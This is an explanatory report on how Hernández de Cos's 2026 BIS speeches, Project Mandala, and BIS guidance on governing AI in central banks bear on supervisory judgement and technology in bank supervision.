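The Basel Committee's rulebook is now about 1,850 pages long. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), his Geneva lecture of 4 March, Hernández de Cos asked whether authorities could simplify regulation without making banks less safe. He offered several ideas for discussion, two of them about supervisors' own work, and stressed that they were not policy recommendations.

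One option Hernández de Cos raised was to move some of the complexity from regulation to supervision. A rule has to cover many different banks, so it accumulates exceptions, whereas a supervisor can assess one bank's risks. But this works only if supervisors find a bank's weaknesses and act in time. He said they need suitable powers, tools, resources and procedures to do so, and that the procedures should allow "constrained judgment". He also wanted more international guidance, because similar banks may face different requirements if authorities supervise differently.

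In the Geneva passage, "tools" could mean suptech, but supervisors also use the word for the measures they can take against a bank, such as a formal warning. Hernández de Cos used it in that second sense in his Basel speech two months later. The Geneva passage is compatible with more AI in supervision, but he does not call for it there.

The other idea was to use technology to make compliance cheaper. He cited estimates that supervisory reporting accounts for about 1.5% of European banks' operating costs, and named the BIS's Project Mandala as an example of regulatory and supervisory technology that could help.

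Later, in a passage on new risks, he said in half a sentence that AI can improve efficiency and insight and "support supervisors and regulators in their tasks". He then warned of opaque chains of decisions and of models that behave alike because firms trained them on similar data. As in 2019, he applied the warning to firms in the market and not to the authorities.

### What Project Mandala automates

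Mandala is a prototype for checking that a cross-border payment complies with the rules before any money moves. The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops experimental technology for central banks, built it with the central banks of Australia, Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. The project team described the first phase in BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024), which appeared eight months before Hernández de Cos took over. The system works in four steps:

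1. The sender's bank enters the two countries, the type of transaction and the amount.
2. A rules engine, which holds regulations translated into code, lists the checks that apply. It can ask the receiving bank or a central bank for rules it lacks.
3. A proof engine runs the checks and produces cryptographic proofs, which another bank can verify without seeing the customer's data.
4. The proofs accompany the payment, and the receiving bank verifies them instead of repeating every check.

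One test case was a loan from Singapore to Malaysia. A Malaysian company needs its central bank's approval before its foreign-currency debt to unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit. A company that owes 80 million, for example, needs approval to borrow another 30 million. At present the company declares its debts and shows the approval letter to its own bank, which reports the loan to the central bank afterwards. With Mandala, the lender's bank and the central bank check the limit jointly before the payment, and neither learns the other's exact figures. The central bank can then follow the company's borrowing on a dashboard.

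The Korean test case involved more arithmetic. A Korean investor might buy $150,000 of unlisted Australian debt securities, offset $60,000 that the seller already owes it, and transfer only $90,000. The $100,000 reporting threshold applies to the purchase, so the investor must report it to the Bank of Korea even though the transfer is below the threshold. The offset needs a separate report. Purchases above $5,000 also add up over the calendar year, so two of $60,000 would together trigger a report. Korean banks check all this by hand. Software can do it well, because each rule is a comparison between a number and a limit.

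The project team chose rules of this kind, along with checks against sanctions lists. People still handle everything that can't be reduced to a list or a number. Banks interpret the official rules and decide how to apply them, and in the Malaysian case officials decide whether to approve a loan. The first phase did not cover closer investigation of risky customers or of who really owns a company. It also left open who is legally liable if a commercial bank relies on an outdated rule in a central bank's part of the system.

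Mandala is a weak example of AI in supervision, and Hernández de Cos did not call it AI. It applies rules that people have written into code. The project team mentioned machine learning only as a later possibility, for extracting rules directly from legal texts. Mandala would probably not qualify as suptech under the stricter definition, which requires big data or AI.

He was also more confident about Project Mandala's benefits than the people who built it. In Geneva he said that such projects demonstrate how technology can "meaningfully reduce costs". The team at the BIS saw potential for lower costs but wanted more analysis to substantiate it. The project's test cases also did not cover the regular returns that banks send to their supervisors, which are the source of the 1.5% figure. The second phase may provide better evidence. According to BIS's *Project Mandala*, it began in November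 2025, under Hernández de Cos, with India, Kuwait and the Philippines among the new partners, and one of its aims is to measure the benefits empirically.

### May 2026: judgement without AI

Hernández de Cos gave his most detailed account of supervisory judgement in *The quest for supervisory effectiveness* (2026), a speech to European supervisors in Basel on 22 May that does not mention AI. He started from the bank failures of March 2023. The banks had met their capital requirements, but their underlying problems were poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models. Later reviews found that supervisors had been slow to deal with these problems even when they had early warnings.

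He traced the delays through the stages of supervision. Supervisors may define an inspection so narrowly that it leaves out governance. When they do examine it, high profits can hide the weakness, and supervisors may rate the bank too highly. When they find a problem, some avoid formal measures for fear of a legal challenge and rely on informal advice with no deadline. "Judgment is the foundation of supervision", he said, and it underpins each of these stages.

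AI would help with some of these failures more than others. A program that reads board minutes or complaints might lead a supervisor to widen an inspection. A model that relies on profits and capital ratios would probably repeat the second mistake, because those figures looked healthy. No model can make supervisors willing to act, and the Basel Committee had already worried in 2024 that technology might weaken that willingness. More warnings would not have solved the main problem in 2023 if it was that supervisors hesitated over the warnings they already had.

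The only technology he asked for was robust IT to track supervisors' findings and ensure that banks resolve them quickly. An ordinary database could do that, and it may be a better investment than a prediction model for an authority that loses track of its findings, though he did not make that comparison.

He also argued that an authority should decide openly how much risk of error it will accept, including false positives, because trying to prevent every bank failure would stop banks from taking reasonable risks. This idea applies to AI tools more easily than anything else in the speech. A hypothetical tool might rate 100 banks, of which ten are weak. On a strict setting, it flags 12 banks, six of them weak, and misses four. On a looser setting, it flags 30, nine of them weak, and misses one. The looser setting finds three more weak banks but raises 15 more false alarms. A data scientist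 can calculate this trade-off, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how many inspectors the authority has and how much damage a failure would do. His argument implies that senior management should choose the setting and record why.

In 2019 he called human judgment essential to supervision but said little about how supervisors should exercise it. By 2026 he was distinguishing such judgment from "unconstrained discretion" and asking for procedures to keep it consistent.

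### September 2026: the Mumbai speech

*Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026), which Hernández de Cos gave in Mumbai on 10 September, is his longest treatment of AI that year, but it concerns the economy and does not cover supervisors' own tools. He discussed the investment boom in data centres, the effect of AI on productivity and jobs, and differences between countries. On financial stability, he was worried about cyberattacks and about AI companies that borrow heavily against uncertain future earnings.

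Near the end he concluded that AI "raises the premium on measurement, judgment, policy agility" and international cooperation. His reason was that AI makes the economy harder to assess, so the remark is not a view on suptech. Central banks already struggle to estimate how much an economy can produce without raising inflation, and rapid structural change can make their errors larger. He did not say whether central banks should respond with better statistics, more AI or more economists.

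### How a central bank can govern its own AI

The BIS published practical advice on the subject, *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, in January 2025, six months before he started. It was prepared by a task force from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and one of the task force's two leaders was a member of BIS staff. The advice covers all of a central bank's work, from forecasting to printing banknotes, including supervision. Hernández de Cos did not commission this work, and it does not represent his opinion.

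In supervision, the task force found central banks using machine learning and generative AI to draw insights from supervisory information, and other AI tools to monitor credit risk. It also listed two Innovation Hub projects that use AI more directly than Mandala does. In Project Aurora, machine learning detected money-laundering networks in artificial transaction data more effectively than traditional methods. Project Raven is meant to help authorities assess how well their financial sectors can withstand cyberattacks.

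The task force sorted the risks into eight groups: strategic, operational, information security, computer systems, outside suppliers, the models themselves, ethical and environmental effects, and reputation. Several matter particularly to a supervisor:

- **False or unstable answers.** A generative model can invent facts, or give different answers to similar questions. Its fluent style can also make staff less careful about checking.
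- **Leaks.** An employee may paste confidential data into a prompt, and the provider may store it or use it for training.
- **Excessive permissions.** Someone may give a tool that only needs to read documents the power to delete them.
- **Dependence on suppliers.** If staff do not understand AI, the authority has to rely more on outside companies, and if there are only a few of these it has little bargaining power.
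- **Unexplained results.** An authority may be unable to give evidence of the reasoning behind a decision.

The last risk is especially serious in supervision because a bank can challenge a measure in court. Dependence on suppliers is linked to the competition for experts that Hernández de Cos described in 2022, since an authority that cannot hire specialists has to buy their work from outside.

To manage these risks, the task force recommended adapting the three lines of defence, a model that many financial institutions already use to divide responsibility for risk. The right-hand column shows how the model would apply to a hypothetical tool that looks for loans in the wrong risk class.

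| Line | Job | With the loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| First: staff who use or run the tool | Identify its risks, test it and monitor it | Inspectors check a sample of its results every month |
| Second: risk control and compliance | Set policies and challenge the first line's assessment | Risk managers ask how many errors the tool misses, and which data it may use |
| Third: audit | Give an independent view of whether the controls work | Auditors test whether the tool treats small banks fairly, and whether the monthly checks took place |

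Monitoring has to continue after a tool passes its first tests, because the data can change.

The three lines partly answer the question of who checks the supervisor's own models. Auditors are independent of the people who built the tool, but they work for the same authority and may share its assumptions. A small authority may also have too few specialists to staff all three lines. If the only person who understands the model is the one who built it, the second and third lines can check little beyond the paperwork.

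The task force proposed ten actions. A central bank should set up an AI committee with members from different fields, agree on principles, and write or update its rules. It should keep an inventory of its AI tools and work out which processes and people they affect. It should then assess the risks in detail, monitor the tools regularly, and report anomalies and incidents. It should also train staff and keep revising the arrangements.

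Most of the other actions depend on the inventory, since an authority cannot monitor a tool it does not know about. Staff may already be using public chatbots without telling the IT department. The task force suggested looking for such use in network traffic and blocking public models except for activities that carry no risk. Blocking alone could lead staff to use chatbots on their own phones, so an authority probably also needs to offer an approved alternative.

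The task force advised central banks to start new projects with internal work that is not critical to their functions. It also advised them to classify each project by the sensitivity of its data, choose controls to match, and test those controls before using the tool. Its examples of practices to prohibit include training generative models on sensitive information and publishing AI-generated documents without proper review because time is short.

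Two of its controls could take a lot of staff time if an authority applied them literally. The first is that a human expert should treat every generative result as a draft and review it. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to summarise a bank's file, and a model does it in one. If the analyst can check the summary against marked passages in 20 minutes, the authority saves 39 minutes. If checking it means rereading the whole file, which takes 50 minutes, the saving falls to nine. The tool's value therefore depends heavily on whether it shows the source of each statement.

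The second is that central banks should use only AI results they can explain. This is reasonable when a result is used to justify a measure against a bank, but applying it to every use would rule out much of generative AI, since even developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular sentence. A workable version might require staff to be able to justify the conclusion from the evidence, even if they cannot explain the model's internal steps.

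### Interest, readiness and the case for speed

The BIS's figures on central banks' interest in AI come from a survey that also predates Hernández de Cos's time there. The Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central banks that works on statistics, ran the survey in autumn 2024. It covered 60 jurisdictions, according to Naudon's *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML* (2025). The Committee published the results in April 2025 in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, by Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues.

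Some of the figures reappear in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, which the BIS published in October 2025, three months into his term. A third of the central banks were discussing internal uses of AI extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. These figures measure interest in AI, which may not reflect how many working tools a central bank has.

The Committee's next report, Cova's *AI readiness in central banks*, appeared on 28 October 2026. Cova wrote that central banks were increasingly interested in AI because it could support a wide range of their activities. The shift from governance to readiness is useful because an authority can have sound rules for AI and still lack the data, computers or staff to use it.

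Other evidence suggests that AI remained marginal in many central banks. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* reports on a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a research group, with a working group of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. The survey found that AI was not a core part of operations at most central banks, and that those that had gone furthest with it were the most cautious about its risks. One participant said that AI helps central banks see more, but "decisions must remain with people".

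The link between experience and caution has at least two possible explanations. Central banks may discover problems by using AI, in which case those that have not started probably underestimate the risks. Or the institutions that use AI most may be large ones with big risk departments, which would be cautious about any new technology. Ten central banks are too few to decide between the two explanations, and managing reserves differs from supervising banks.

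The case for moving faster rests on the gap between authorities and the firms they oversee, which the Cambridge surveys had documented. The BIS task force's list of risks partly supports that case, because it includes staff knowing too little about AI, which can leave a central bank at a strategic disadvantage and more exposed to threats. An authority that postpones AI until it has perfect controls still faces that risk, even though it avoids the risks of using the technology.

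The disagreement is mostly about which tasks should come first. Early trials on public documents would teach staff how models fail, at little risk to any bank. Moving quickly is harder to defend when a model's output affects a bank's rating or capital requirement, since an error could impose costs on a sound bank or leave a weak one uncorrected. The advice to start with non-critical internal work fits both positions, as long as the authority acts on it.
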